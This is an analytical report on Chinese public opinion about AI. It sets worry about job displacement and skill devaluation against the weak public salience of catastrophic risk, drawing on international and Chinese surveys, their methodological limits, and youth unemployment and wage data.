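# Chinese public opinion about AI: fear of job loss and the weak place of catastrophic risk

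## The claim about Chinese opinion and the setting it describes

A common view is that people in China worry about artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a threat to their work. On this view, the concern that AI could kill on a vast scale or escape human control has no popular following there, although campaigners in the United States and Britain have made it a public cause.

The Chinese public is still among the most optimistic in the world about AI, according to international polls, including one by the accounting firm KPMG. Shujing He, a Beijing analyst at the research firm Plenum, told the Associated Press in *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) that she saw far less anti-AI feeling in China than elsewhere. Observers find this combination of optimism and worry puzzling. More than half of the population now uses generative AI, which produces text and images. Yet 71.59 percent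 of respondents to a 2025 survey of young people by the Communist Party's newspaper, cited in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". Only the cost of housing and living ranked higher. Because the survey combined good jobs and AI in one item, we can't tell how many of those respondents had AI in mind.

Journalists care whether the description is right because it is a story about layoffs in a country whose government is pushing AI into every industry. China analysts care because they want to know what the leadership will do. Matt Sheehan argues in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that Chinese officials have come to fear both job losses from AI and the public's fear of those losses. The description also matters to researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing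 serious harm. If ordinary Chinese people do not press for limits on dangerous systems, any Chinese support for such limits has to come from experts and officials.

The claim about catastrophe is harder to establish because it concerns the absence of a worry. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked about a dozen people who inform Chinese regulation and company policy to rank a list of AI risks, including employment and catastrophic risk, by how much each worried them over the coming decade. In 2024 they ranked jobs sixth out of seven, so they must have ranked catastrophic risk above jobs unless it came last. In 2026 they ranked jobs second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of every other risk, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and people who advise regulators are a poor stand-in for the public. ChinaTalk's long account of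 what Chinese people complain about, from layoffs to cloned voices, does not mention extinction or loss of control, though an omission from one article is only weak evidence.

### Terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes death or disruption on a vast scale. It includes human extinction and loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Mass unemployment needs a separate term, even though it might also count as disruption on a vast scale. The question is whether people fear for their jobs or fear something else, and a single term would hide the difference.

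Job displacement is the loss of a job, or of its pay and standing, because AI or a machine does the work. The Associated Press interviewed two workers who describe both kinds of loss. Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, heard his boss ask whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, still has work, some of it training an AI model to translate, but says the industry's pay has fallen by more than half. It is hard to tell how much of either loss AI caused, because employers in a slow economy also cut staff and rates for other reasons.

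AI anxiety (AI焦虑) is a popular Chinese term for the fear of being replaced by AI or left behind by people who use it better. Selena Guo, who leads research on technology and society at the advisory firm China Policy, told ChinaTalk that workers typically think that if they do not learn OpenClaw, an AI agent that became a craze in China, an employer will hire someone who has. This anxiety makes people use AI more, so high usage is weak evidence of approval, and people who use AI heavily may still dread it. Fei told the Associated Press that even if AI turned out to be a disaster that replaced all humans, people had to use it for now because everyone else did.

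Writers on the subject often run together three things that can come apart:

- Private belief is what a person actually thinks. Nobody observes it directly.
- A survey answer is what that person tells a pollster. It depends on the wording, on the options offered, and on whether a frank reply feels safe and proper.
- Public debate is what appears in the press, on social media and in open protest. Censors, editors and platform algorithms all shape it, and so does the simple matter of which topics people find worth raising.

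Someone might tell a pollster that an AI catastrophe is quite possible but never bring it up unprompted. A survey would then show concern that a search of social media would not, and both results would be accurate. The reverse can happen with jobs, where a few viral posts may give an impression of panic that a representative sample would not support.

Wang Hanyang, a Chinese technology writer and former AI founder, complained to ChinaTalk that the people who explain China to American technology leaders are mostly in their thirties and forties, grew up with fast economic growth and studied abroad. In his view, they do not represent Chinese people "in the slightest". This is one man's opinion, but it is a reason for caution about foreign reports that rely on a few English-speaking contacts.

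### How widely people and firms use AI

China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), which relays a report by the China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that counts internet users. According to a summary in the Party newspaper, People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026), about 76 percent of users ask it questions, 47.8 percent use it for pictures or video, and 32.5 percent use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. That last group is more than 220 million people, who can judge for themselves how much of the job AI could do.

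Journalists writing about AI use by Chinese firms most often quote figures from the market research company IDC. It put the share of Chinese industrial enterprises using large AI models and agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) at 9.6 percent in 2024 and 47.5 percent in 2025. The Associated Press was still citing these numbers in August 2026, but China Daily's *AI powering China's industrial evolution* had published them in August 2025, so they describe the situation no later than mid-2025. China Daily also reported IDC's finding that the share of firms using such systems in several areas of their operations rose from 1.7 to 35 percent.

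A fivefold rise in about a year deserves some suspicion. The official figure, reported by People's Daily in June 2026, put AI use among larger manufacturers at just over 30 percent, lower than the 47.5 percent IDC found a year earlier. The gap likely comes from which firms each body asked and how much use it took for a firm to say yes. Definitions of the technology do not explain it, because the official figure covers AI in general and should be higher than a count of large models and agents alone. It seems safe to conclude that a substantial minority of Chinese industrial firms use AI in some form and that the share has grown fast, though the exact pace is uncertain.

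### The job market since 2022

AI reached Chinese workplaces when the job market was already weak. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), economic growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, the second-lowest rate in at least forty years, and a property crisis and local government debt followed. Growth recovered to 5.4 percent in 2023. In a later essay, Sheehan writes that the recovery never fully reached ordinary wage earners. He describes young people who could not find work and employees whose salaries were cut and promotions stopped, but he admits that this is largely an impression.

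Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 in cities reached a record 21.3 percent in June 2023. The government then stopped publishing the figure and later that year adopted a new method that leaves out students, so numbers from before and after the change are not comparable. Under the new method, the rate follows the academic year, with a low in June and a peak in August once graduates start looking for work. *中, 7월 실업률 '17.9%'로 급등…11개월 만에 최고치* (박, 2026) gives the summer figures up to July 2026, and *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) gives the figure for August 2026.

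| Urban unemployment, ages 16 to 24, excluding students | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13.2% | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 2025 | 14.5% | 17.8% | 18.9% |
| 2026 | 14.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |

Nearly one in five young people in the labour force was out of work in August 2026, which ties the record under the new method. But the August peak has barely moved in three years, while firms' use of AI grew several times over. The June low rose by 1.7 points. If AI were already putting young people out of work on a large scale, one would expect a clearer trend, although the rate would also miss anyone who gave up looking or went back to university. On these numbers, the fear of AI looks more like a new worry on top of an old one about jobs than a response to a measured rise in unemployment caused by AI.

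Unemployment is highest among the young. In October 2026 the youth rate was 17.2 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for ages 25 to 29 and 3.9 percent for ages 30 to 59, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). Overall urban unemployment was 5.1 percent. It averaged 5.2 percent over the first ten months of the year, the same as in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

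The number of graduates competing for jobs also keeps growing. A record 12.7 million students were due to graduate in 2026, nearly 4 percent more than the year before, according to *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026). The education ministry expects 12.99 million graduates in 2027, according to 王 and 王 in *2027届全国普通高校毕业生规模预计1299万人* (2026). In the first article, Zhaopeng Xing, an economist at the bank ANZ, attributes the pressure on jobs to both weak domestic demand and employers' adoption of AI.

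Pay has grown slowly, though it rose faster in 2025 than in 2024. *31省份去年平均工资出炉* (林, 2026) gives the official averages for 2025. Pay at private urban employers rose 3.0 percent to 71,590 yuan, after a 1.7 percent rise in 2024. Pay at other urban employers, which include state firms, joint-stock companies and foreign-owned companies, rose 4.3 percent to 129,441 yuan, after a 2.8 percent rise in 2024. These averages are a poor guide to what a new graduate can expect, but they do show what is at stake for people like Fei. Software and information technology is the top-earning industry in the better-paid group, with an average of 248,752 yuan, and programming is among the work that AI does best.

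Most Chinese workers are not in that position. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72 percent do jobs that require physical presence, such as farming, construction, delivery, cooking and factory work, compared with 47 percent in the United States. The estimate is rough, combining official and private data, and robots may eventually do many of those jobs. For now, it suggests that the workers with most to fear from AI software are a minority, disproportionately young people who studied for years to get a desk job. State employees with desk jobs have less to fear because their posts are unusually secure.

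### AI Plus and the bodies that make policy

In August 2025 the Chinese government adopted AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through the economy and society by 2030. The plan aims for uptake of what it calls new-generation intelligent devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets are not directly comparable with IDC's figure, which is a share of industrial firms. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the Associated Press that China stands out because its government is intent on spreading AI across the economy, which may bring AI into some fields sooner than in other countries.

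AI Plus also contains a clause on jobs, which calls for stronger assessment of AI's employment risks and for steering resources toward uses that create work. When Sheehan pointed this out to people, some replied that a government so worried about job losses would be unlikely to publish a plan to accelerate AI. This tension recurs throughout Chinese policy on AI and work, because the state has to calm workers' fears about the technology while also being its chief promoter.

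"Party-state" is the usual name for the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, taken as one system. Five of its bodies matter most here.

- The State Council is China's cabinet. It issued AI Plus, and the ministries answer to it.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, with control of content as its main concern. It wrote the country's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and it led the drafting of those on generative AI.
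- The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy. Sheehan believes that China's leaders made it the coordinator of AI policy in the second half of 2023, because they wanted an agency that would weigh growth against control.
- The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security handles employment, social insurance and labour disputes. In January 2026 it promised policy documents on employment in response to AI.
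- The All-China Federation of Trade Unions is the only legal union organisation, with roughly 300 million members on paper. Eli Friedman, a sociologist at Cornell University who studies it, told ChinaTalk that its officials have an impossible task: the state orders them to represent workers and forbids them to confront management or lead a strike.

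## International polls and what their optimism figures measure

The Chinese public's reputation for optimism about AI comes mostly from two international surveys, one by the market research company Ipsos and one by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Both found that people in China rate the technology much more favorably than people in the United States do. A survey that asked people about their own jobs found almost no gap between the two countries.

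### What the pollsters asked

Since 2022, Ipsos has asked people in many countries whether they agree with a list of statements about AI. For the 2025 round, it polled 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Across those countries, 59 percent agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". More than 85 percent agreed in China and fewer than 45 percent in the United States, Zilan Qian reports in a 2026 essay for the magazine Asterisk.

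The Chinese figure is therefore at least 26 points above the world average and the American figure at least 14 points below it. Comparing only these two countries makes China look more unusual than it is, because Americans are gloomier than most. People in several of China's neighbours give similar answers to the Chinese. Chinese and Indonesian respondents were the most likely to say that AI products excite them, and fewer than half in each country said the products make them nervous.

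Ipsos also asked about practical effects. In China, 78 percent expected AI to reduce the time it takes them to get things done, compared with 56 percent worldwide. Chinese respondents were more hopeful than North Americans and Europeans about AI's effect on the job market and on their own jobs. Ipsos supplied the 2025 Chinese data to Stanford but may not have included them in its own published reports, which would make them harder for outsiders to check.

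The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for their 2025 study. They measured trust at work by asking whether people rely on AI output when making decisions, and whether they feel comfortable giving AI tools the information a task requires. Trust in this sense is closer to willingness to use a tool than to faith in the technology. Qian reports 73 percent trust and 88 percent intentional use among Chinese respondents, compared with 52 and 48 percent among Americans. Qian may have switched the two American numbers, because Stanford HAI describes trust as several points lower than use in most Western countries. Either way, China is more than 20 points higher on both measures.

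The financial data company S&P Global (2026) asked adult internet users whether AI might replace their jobs. About half agreed in China and the United States, compared with two-thirds in South Korea and India. Young adults in India agreed strongly, while the fear was milder in China and South Korea.

| What respondents said | China | United States | Where the figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | over 85% | under 45% | Asterisk |
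| They trust AI at work (Melbourne and KPMG) | 73% | about half | Asterisk |
| They use AI intentionally at work (Melbourne and KPMG) | 88% | about half | Asterisk |
| AI might replace their job | about half | about half | S&P Global |

Because the last question uses the word "might", anyone who thinks losing their job is possible, however unlikely, could agree with it. When Ipsos asked people around the world how likely AI was to replace their current job within five years, 11 percent answered "very likely", about a quarter "somewhat likely" and 56 percent "not likely". The S&P Global result therefore better supports the conclusion that Chinese and American workers have similar views on this question than the conclusion that half of either group expects to be out of work.

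Answers also depend on whose job the question is about. Research on China by the bank Citigroup found that most respondents believe AI will replace many jobs, but are more divided about their own. A headline about how many Chinese people "fear AI will take jobs" could come from either question, and the two would give quite different numbers.

### Polls that leave China out or average it away

Some widely quoted international polls do not include China. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 report on 25 countries, found more people concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but Pew did not poll in China. China appears in the results only because Pew asked people elsewhere whether they trusted it to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries, a median of 27 percent did, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 53 percent for the European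 Union.

Stanford HAI also reports results from a survey Ipsos ran with Google, which asked whether AI is more likely to create jobs or to eliminate them. In the United States, 67 percent expected it to eliminate jobs. In India, South Korea and Japan, more than 60 percent expected it to create more jobs than it eliminates. Chinese answers to this question would be very useful, but China is not among the 19 countries that Stanford HAI charts from the survey.

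*AI Fears Overtake Climate as Top Concern Globally* (Chaiyaporn, 2026), published on a Thai news site in October 2026, claimed that AI had overtaken global warming as the main concern of ordinary citizens, and called this a surprising turn in public opinion. The claim probably goes back to the annual risk survey of the insurer AXA, published two weeks earlier. In that survey, experts moved AI and big data from fourth place to first, but the general public still put climate change first, in every age group (Ipsos, *AXA Future Risks Report 2026*, 2026). Among the public, AI rose from seventh place to second.

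That is a steep rise in one year. For AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries ranked 20 risks by their potential impact on society. But the result is very weak evidence about Chinese opinion. In the previous year's edition, 1,000 of the 23,000 respondents lived in China and 5,000 in the United States, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025). If the 2026 sample was similar, Chinese answers made up about 4 percent of the total, and Chinese opinion could have moved in the opposite direction without changing the ranking. The category "AI and big data" is also very broad, and someone who ranks it second may be thinking of privacy, fraud, unemployment or human extinction.

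### Who answers, and how

Surveys about AI are easy to misread even in countries where people speak freely. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed research mainly from North America and Europe. They warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, whom they sample and when they ask. They also distinguish what people think about AI from how they feel about it and what they do about it, and they found that the vast majority of survey questions deal with what people think. This is a particular problem for interpreting Chinese polls, because the dispute over them is largely about what people feel when they judge AI favourably.

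The most obvious distortion comes from the sample. The University of Melbourne and KPMG recruited respondents online, and Stanford HAI notes that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. Chinese usage figures suggest that this effect is large. The survey found that more than 80 percent of Chinese workers used AI regularly on the job, which would be more than 580 million of the roughly 730 million people in work. The official count, which came at least a year later, was 700 million generative AI users of all ages, and only about a third of them used it for office paperwork. The comparison is inexact because some workers use other kinds of AI. Even so, the survey can hardly describe farmers, builders and delivery riders, though it probably describes people with desk jobs fairly well.

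Stanford HAI points to a similar mismatch across countries. In the survey, workers in emerging economies use AI most, but in data on whole populations, use rises with national income.

Sampling bias matters less for the question about benefits and drawbacks. Suppose the Chinese respondents to Ipsos represent only 60 percent of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other 40 percent thinks AI has more benefits than drawbacks. National agreement would then be 60 percent of 85 percent, or 51 percent, which is still above the American figure. The real effect must be much smaller, since many people outside the panels presumably like AI too. Sampling could therefore raise the Chinese figure by many points, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

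The effect of translation is harder to assess. "Nervous" covers anything from mild unease to dread, and a translator has to pick a Chinese word within that range. A stronger word would lower the share who agree, and a weaker word would raise it, even if opinion in the two countries were the same. The same problem applies to "drawbacks", "excited" and "trust". This kind of error matters most when the differences between countries are small. It is less likely to explain a gap of 40 points, particularly when several differently worded questions show a gap in the same direction.

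Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, out of politeness or to get through the questionnaire. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and its strength varies between cultures. It can affect Ipsos' results because nearly all the questions ask for agreement. The list includes a partial check, since a habit of agreeing would raise agreement with both "make me excited" and "make me nervous". Chinese respondents agreed with the first far more often than with the second, and the share who said they were nervous was below the world average of 52 percent. Acquiescence may still add a few points to the Chinese figures.

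Ipsos did its 2025 polling in spring, before the government adopted AI Plus and about a year before the rush to install OpenClaw. Opinion can change quickly, as it did in India, where the share who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. The Chinese figures are therefore weak evidence about the mood at the end of 2026, especially since Sheehan's contacts had become much more worried about jobs by early 2026.

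### Preference falsification and the list experiment

Preference falsification means giving an answer one does not believe because the true one seems unsafe or improper. It would produce a different pattern of answers from a habit of agreeing. A respondent who wants to sound loyal to a government that promotes AI would say yes to "excited" and no to "nervous", which is the pattern Ipsos found in China. But people who simply like AI would answer the same way, so the answers alone cannot show which explanation is right.

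Researchers who suspect that people are hiding their views can use a list experiment. It estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion, such as "The government is spreading AI too fast", without any of them stating it.

1. The researchers divide 2,000 people at random into two groups of 1,000.
2. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I drink tea every day" and "I have travelled by plane this year". Each person reports only how many of the four are true for them, never which ones.
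3. The second group sees the same four statements plus the sensitive one, and again reports only a number.
4. The researchers compare the averages. Say the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.2. Because chance alone decided who went into which group, the harmless statements should account for about 1.8 in both. The remaining 0.4 comes from the sensitive statement, so an estimated 40 percent of people agree with it.
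5. The researchers also put the statement to people directly. If only 25 percent agree when they have to say so openly, about 15 percent of people are concealing their view.

Someone who answers "2" doesn't reveal which two statements are true of them. The protection fails if all five apply, because the answer "5" shows that every statement is true. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

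This privacy makes the estimate less precise. In the example, if individual answers vary by about one statement around the average, the 40 percent has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, compared with less than 3 for a direct question to 1,000 people. The method also assumes that the extra statement does not change how people count the others. In practice, some respondents count less carefully when the list is longer, which lowers the estimate.

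Political scientists have used the method in China to measure support for the party-state. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four list experiments in an online survey and found support about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90 percent of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, while the list estimates were between 50 and 70 percent. The exact size of the difference is open to argument, because careless counting by respondents would make the list estimates too low and any remaining fear would make them too high.

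Both studies concerned political support, and it is unclear how far their results apply to AI. Preferring slower use of a technology is much less dangerous than opposing the Party. Chinese workers have complained about AI to foreign reporters under their own names, and most young respondents told the Party's own newspaper that they worried about good jobs and AI. Chinese respondents are therefore probably not very afraid to tell Ipsos that AI makes them nervous.

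If the political results did apply in full, taking 25 points off the Chinese figure for benefits over drawbacks would still leave at least 60 percent, well above the American figure. Taking off 40 points, the largest difference that Carter, Carter and Schick's results suggest, would leave about 45 percent and close most or all of the gap. So preference falsification could explain the difference between the two countries only if Chinese people were as guarded about AI as the highest estimates suggest they are about the Party, which seems unlikely. Indonesia is another reason for doubt. Its people report high excitement and low nervousness much as people in China do, but they live under competitive elections and can criticise their government far more freely.

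### Qian's objection to the questions

Qian argues that a question about whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks cannot separate enthusiasm from the belief that AI is important, inevitable and too risky to miss. This criticism would apply even if every respondent were honest and the sample were perfect. She compares AI to learning English, which Chinese people have long described as beneficial because they associate it with modernity and the future, although many of them have little practical use for it. Someone could likewise call AI beneficial without enjoying it or gaining anything from it.

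She finds "trust" just as ambiguous. A respondent who says they trust AI may mean that its output is accurate, that the technology is sound in general, or that it will bring opportunities a person must not miss. The Melbourne and KPMG study partly avoids this problem because its questions were about relying on output and sharing information, though an employee may do both because the boss expects it.

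A third ambiguity concerns who benefits. A person might believe that AI will be good for China and bad for their own household, and the Ipsos statement does not specify which to weigh. Qian draws on the memory of xiagang, the mass layoffs from state firms in the late 1990s, which many Chinese people have learned to regard as painful for the workers but necessary for the country. Someone who thinks of AI in that way could agree that it has more benefits than drawbacks while expecting to be among the people who pay for it. (Her larger argument, that this history taught people to treat every new trend as the "last bus", is an explanation of Chinese attitudes more than a point about surveys.)

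Qian also cites figures of 95 percent for willingness to accept AI and 49 percent for the belief that it will replace jobs. She suggests that people may embrace AI quickly because they feel threatened by it. If both figures come from the same sample, at least 44 percent of respondents must have held both views, because only 5 percent were unwilling to accept AI. That overlap would show that acceptance and fear coexist, but not that fear causes acceptance. Testing the causal claim would require checking whether people who fear for their jobs take up AI faster than similar people who do not. Without the sample and the exact questions, the two national percentages are weak evidence for her argument.

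International evidence supports the general point that hope and fear go together. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal across 32 countries and that many people feel both. Students are a good example. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 83 percent of students in the Melbourne and KPMG study regularly use AI in their studies, yet between a quarter and a third say it has reduced their critical thinking or their contact with teachers and classmates.

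However, Qian's objection is weaker against the question about excitement. Someone who sees AI as a burden nobody can refuse might well concede that it has benefits but has little reason to call it exciting, yet Chinese respondents were among the most likely in the world to do so. Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, particularly among people who did well out of the market reforms of the 1990s. She is best read as arguing that the polls overstate how happy people are about AI, though nobody has measured by how much.

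Pollsters could measure reluctant use by asking whether people would prefer AI to spread more slowly, or whether they would still use it at work if their colleagues did not. A poll on usage might count Fei Zhaojun, the laid-off programmer in Beijing, as an enthusiast rather than a reluctant user if it didn't ask why he uses AI.

### Why the gap between countries still counts

The main reply to these doubts is that the difference between China and the West is large and appears in several sources. Ipsos found it when asking about benefits, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG found it when asking about trust and use. A review by Dreksler and colleagues, published before both surveys, noted that people in China and India were often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Chinese optimism was also high before 2025. The share of Chinese respondents who saw more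 benefits than drawbacks rose by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, so it must already have been above 75 percent in 2022.

The Melbourne and KPMG researchers report that the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. Young Chinese graduates are more positive about AI than young American graduates, so the panel's surplus of young graduates does not explain the contrast. But the controls cannot correct for traits the researchers did not measure. People who join online panels in China may be unusually fond of technology for their age and education.

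Agreement between the Ipsos and Melbourne surveys makes a mistake by one pollster a less likely explanation for the results, but it does not rule out a mistake they share, and both used online respondents. Chinese respondents who believed AI was unavoidable would give favourable answers to both. The agreement does show that Chinese and American respondents answer such questions differently, and that the difference is too large to be explained by careless translation or a habit of agreeing. Most of the difference probably reflects different beliefs about AI, but the polls are poor at showing how much of that belief is enthusiasm.

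In the S&P Global result, Chinese respondents were about twice as likely as Americans to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, but about equally likely to think it might replace their jobs. Optimism about AI therefore does not seem to reassure people much about employment. Chinese respondents were also less worried about their jobs than Indian or South Korean respondents, which counts against the view that the Chinese public is unusually afraid of losing work to AI.

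## Chinese surveys on AI and work

Surveys conducted in China cover work in more detail than international polls, but their results vary widely. In one, fewer than 10 percent of respondents worried about AI destroying jobs, while in others nearly 80 percent worried about some effect of AI on work. The samples and questions differed, so each figure needs to be reported with its sample and question wording.

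### City residents in 2019 and 2023

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, surveyed city residents about AI in July 2019 (4,000 respondents) and July 2023 (5,000 respondents). Yang and Zhang (2024) compare the two waves in *Cognition and Empowerment*. The Academy sorted 287 cities by size, chose 20 and filled quotas in each so that respondents resembled the local population. The surveys covered only urban internet users aged 18 or over, so they leave out rural residents and people who do not go online.

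Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry AI may replace my job". The Academy converted the ratings to a 100-point scale, and this statement averaged about 45. The score measures the average strength of agreement, not the percentage of people who were worried. It probably means that the typical respondent leaned towards disagreeing. A neutral answer would score 60 if the Academy multiplied answers from 1 to 5 by 20, or 50 if it stretched them to run from 0 to 100.

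Other answers moved toward worry between the two waves. Agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points, optimism fell, and more people felt anxious about not keeping up with technology. But most respondents in 2023 still knew AI as facial recognition, which more than 80 percent had encountered, or as smart home devices. Only 12.5 percent had come across "robot writing". The Academy's figures are a useful baseline because they mostly describe opinion before people had seen AI do office work.

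### Three surveys from 2024 and 2025

PwC surveyed 3,000 employees in mainland China for its *Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey 2024* (2024). The Chinese edition, *2024年期待与忐忑全球职场调研* (2024), reports that 78 percent expected generative AI to fundamentally affect their occupation within ten years, and that 77 percent felt ready to adapt to new ways of working. A fundamental effect could be good or bad, so the 78 percent figure measures how many employees expected change, not how many feared it.

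In a 2025 People's Daily survey, 71.59 percent of young respondents were worried. The survey clearly measured worry, but it asked about good jobs and AI in the same question, so the figure does not isolate worry about AI. ChinaTalk, which reports the figure, does not say how many people the newspaper surveyed or how it recruited them.

In September 2025 the Tencent Research Institute, the technology company's think tank, surveyed more than 3,000 internet users. According to ChinaTalk, nearly 80 percent worried that AI would devalue their professional skills, and younger respondents reported more "occupational anxiety" than older ones. The question about skills probably produces a higher figure than questions about being replaced, because people can say yes to it while still in work, as Du Qinchun, the Chengdu translator, presumably would.

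### The Tencent and Fudan University report

Tencent's survey arm and a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a much larger study in August 2026. They collected 27,115 valid responses in two nationwide online waves, in April and July, according to Quasa's *调查：人们更怕会用AI的人，焦虑相差7.7个百分点* (2026). Since 6,691 people answered both times, the responses came from about 20,400 people. If the waves were similar in size, roughly half of the April respondents answered again in July. Those who did may have been more interested in AI than those who dropped out.

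The best-known results come from the 6,691 people who answered twice. Of these, 62.0 percent worried that someone who knows AI better would replace them, and 54.3 percent worried about AI itself. Press accounts describe the second worry differently. 刘 (2026), in *AI会不会抢走工作？*, a report for China News Service, describes it as fear that AI will take their job. 庄 (2026), in *AI进入职场，真正要面对的可能不是机器*, describes it more specifically as unease that AI can complete the core tasks of their work. A programmer might feel that unease while expecting to stay employed checking the AI's code. The 54.3 percent therefore does not measure how many workers expect to lose their jobs to AI, and that share is likely lower.

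庄, who teaches at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, concludes that anxiety is shifting from machines to other people who use them. The 7.7-point gap is too large to be chance in a sample of this size. But the two items differ in more than the source of the threat, because one is about a future event and the other about something AI can do. Showing a shift would also require earlier data in which fear of the machine was larger. The two fears are hard to separate in practice. If one accountant with AI can do the work of two, the accountant who is laid off loses the job to both a colleague and AI.

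Tencent also sells AI products, so its business benefits from the idea that people who master AI will beat those who do not. This is a reason to want to see the full questionnaire, though it does not suggest that the figures are wrong.

The researchers divided respondents into three groups by AI skill and scored them on two indices.

| Index score | Beginners | Skilled users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
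| Personal anxiety | 60.5 | 71.3 | 10.8 |
| Confidence in adapting | 64.5 | 84.8 | 20.3 |

Quasa gives the scores without the questions or their weights. A score of 71.3 does not mean that 71.3 percent of skilled users are anxious, and it is hard to tell whether 10.8 points is a large or small difference in anxiety. Still, the direction of the difference counts against the common assumption that people fear AI mainly because they do not understand it.

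Skilled users' greater anxiety has at least three possible explanations. 庄 suggests that they know better than beginners how much time AI saves and how fast their older skills are losing value. They may also be more likely to have desk jobs, where AI competes with them directly. Or the anxiety may have come first and driven them to learn, which is close to Qian's suggestion that people take up AI because they feel threatened by it.

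The repeat answers could be used to test that last explanation, but the published results do not show whether people who were anxious in April were more likely to start learning by July. Nearly a third of the people who were not learning AI skills in April had started by July. More than 40 percent of those who had not been considering a change of career direction in April were considering one or already making it by July. These figures leave out people who stopped learning or dropped their plans, and careless answers create false switches in both directions, so the net change was probably smaller.

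Personal anxiety rose over the three months, while opinions about AI's effect on overall employment hardly changed. But among those in the repeat group who used AI at work, 79.0 percent said it let them spend more time on judgement or creative tasks.

### Differences by age and education

In the Academy's survey, respondents aged 18 to 35 were slightly more worried that AI would take their job, while those over 35 were more anxious about keeping up with technology. Cai Fang, an economist at the Academy, gives a plausible explanation in 浙江日报's *人工智能对就业的新一轮冲击调查* (2026). He says the basic skills that get young people their first job are quickly losing value, and older workers find it harder to learn new tools. A recruiter at a large internet company told the newspaper that firms now prefer a senior employee with AI to a team with juniors, who used to learn by writing simple code, entering data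 and replying to customers.

Sixth Tone's *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds* describes an earlier study whose young respondents cared far more about making money with generative AI than about its risks. This fits poorly with the People's Daily result, but both can be true if young people like AI as a product and dislike its effect on hiring.

Zhou (2026), in *Survey reveals job concerns in time of AI*, reported for China Daily that around 80 percent of middle-income to wealthy parents were concerned about AI's effect on their children's future employment. Only about a quarter had done anything concrete about it. The 80 percent figure probably overstates concern among parents in general, because wealthier parents have usually spent more on schooling.

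In the Academy's survey, people without a bachelor's degree were slightly more worried about being replaced. Yet Zhang Dandan of Peking University told 浙江日报 that the risk is greatest in well-paid occupations that require more education, such as accounting, editing, sales and programming. In recruitment data from 300 cities, demand for sales, administrative, finance and legal staff fell by 10 to 30 percent in the first eight months of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The newspaper attributes the fall to AI, although a weak economy would also reduce hiring for these jobs.

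Timing may explain this. In 2023, people still knew automation mainly as machines in factories and at checkouts, which less educated people had more reason to fear. The high anxiety among skilled AI users in 2026 suggests that worry has since shifted toward educated workers, but confirming this would require asking the Academy's question again.

### Employment status and state jobs

In the Tencent and Fudan study, people with less secure jobs worried more about AI. Among flexible workers, who have no fixed employer, 75.5 percent worried that AI would directly affect their own work, compared with 58.9 percent of people with fixed employment. But about 76 percent of each group believed they could adapt through learning and training.

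Quasa attributes the difference to resources. Employers often provide AI tools, training and real projects to practise on, while flexible workers must pay for the tools themselves and lose income when they stop to learn. But a lack of resources should also make flexible workers less confident that they can adapt, and they were not. The consequences of losing work may matter more. Gig workers are excluded from many welfare provisions, as ChinaTalk notes, so the same chance of losing work is more serious for a delivery rider than for an office employee.

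State employees are at the other end of the scale. Some experts estimate that about 50 million people in China are on a government-funded payroll. The most desirable posts come with bianzhi, a place in an official headcount funded by the government budget, and are almost impossible to lose. AI can already do much of the writing these posts involve, but the budget still funds the posts. A former organiser for the Communist Youth League told ChinaTalk that by the end of 2025 they were using the Chinese model DeepSeek for more than 80 percent of their speeches and meeting summaries.

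Bob Chen, a venture investor who used to do economic research for the Academy, adds that most of a bureaucrat's work is dealing with people. Security concerns also keep many government records on paper and disks, out of AI's reach. These interviews give good reasons for state employees to worry less, but unlike a survey, they do not show how many do.

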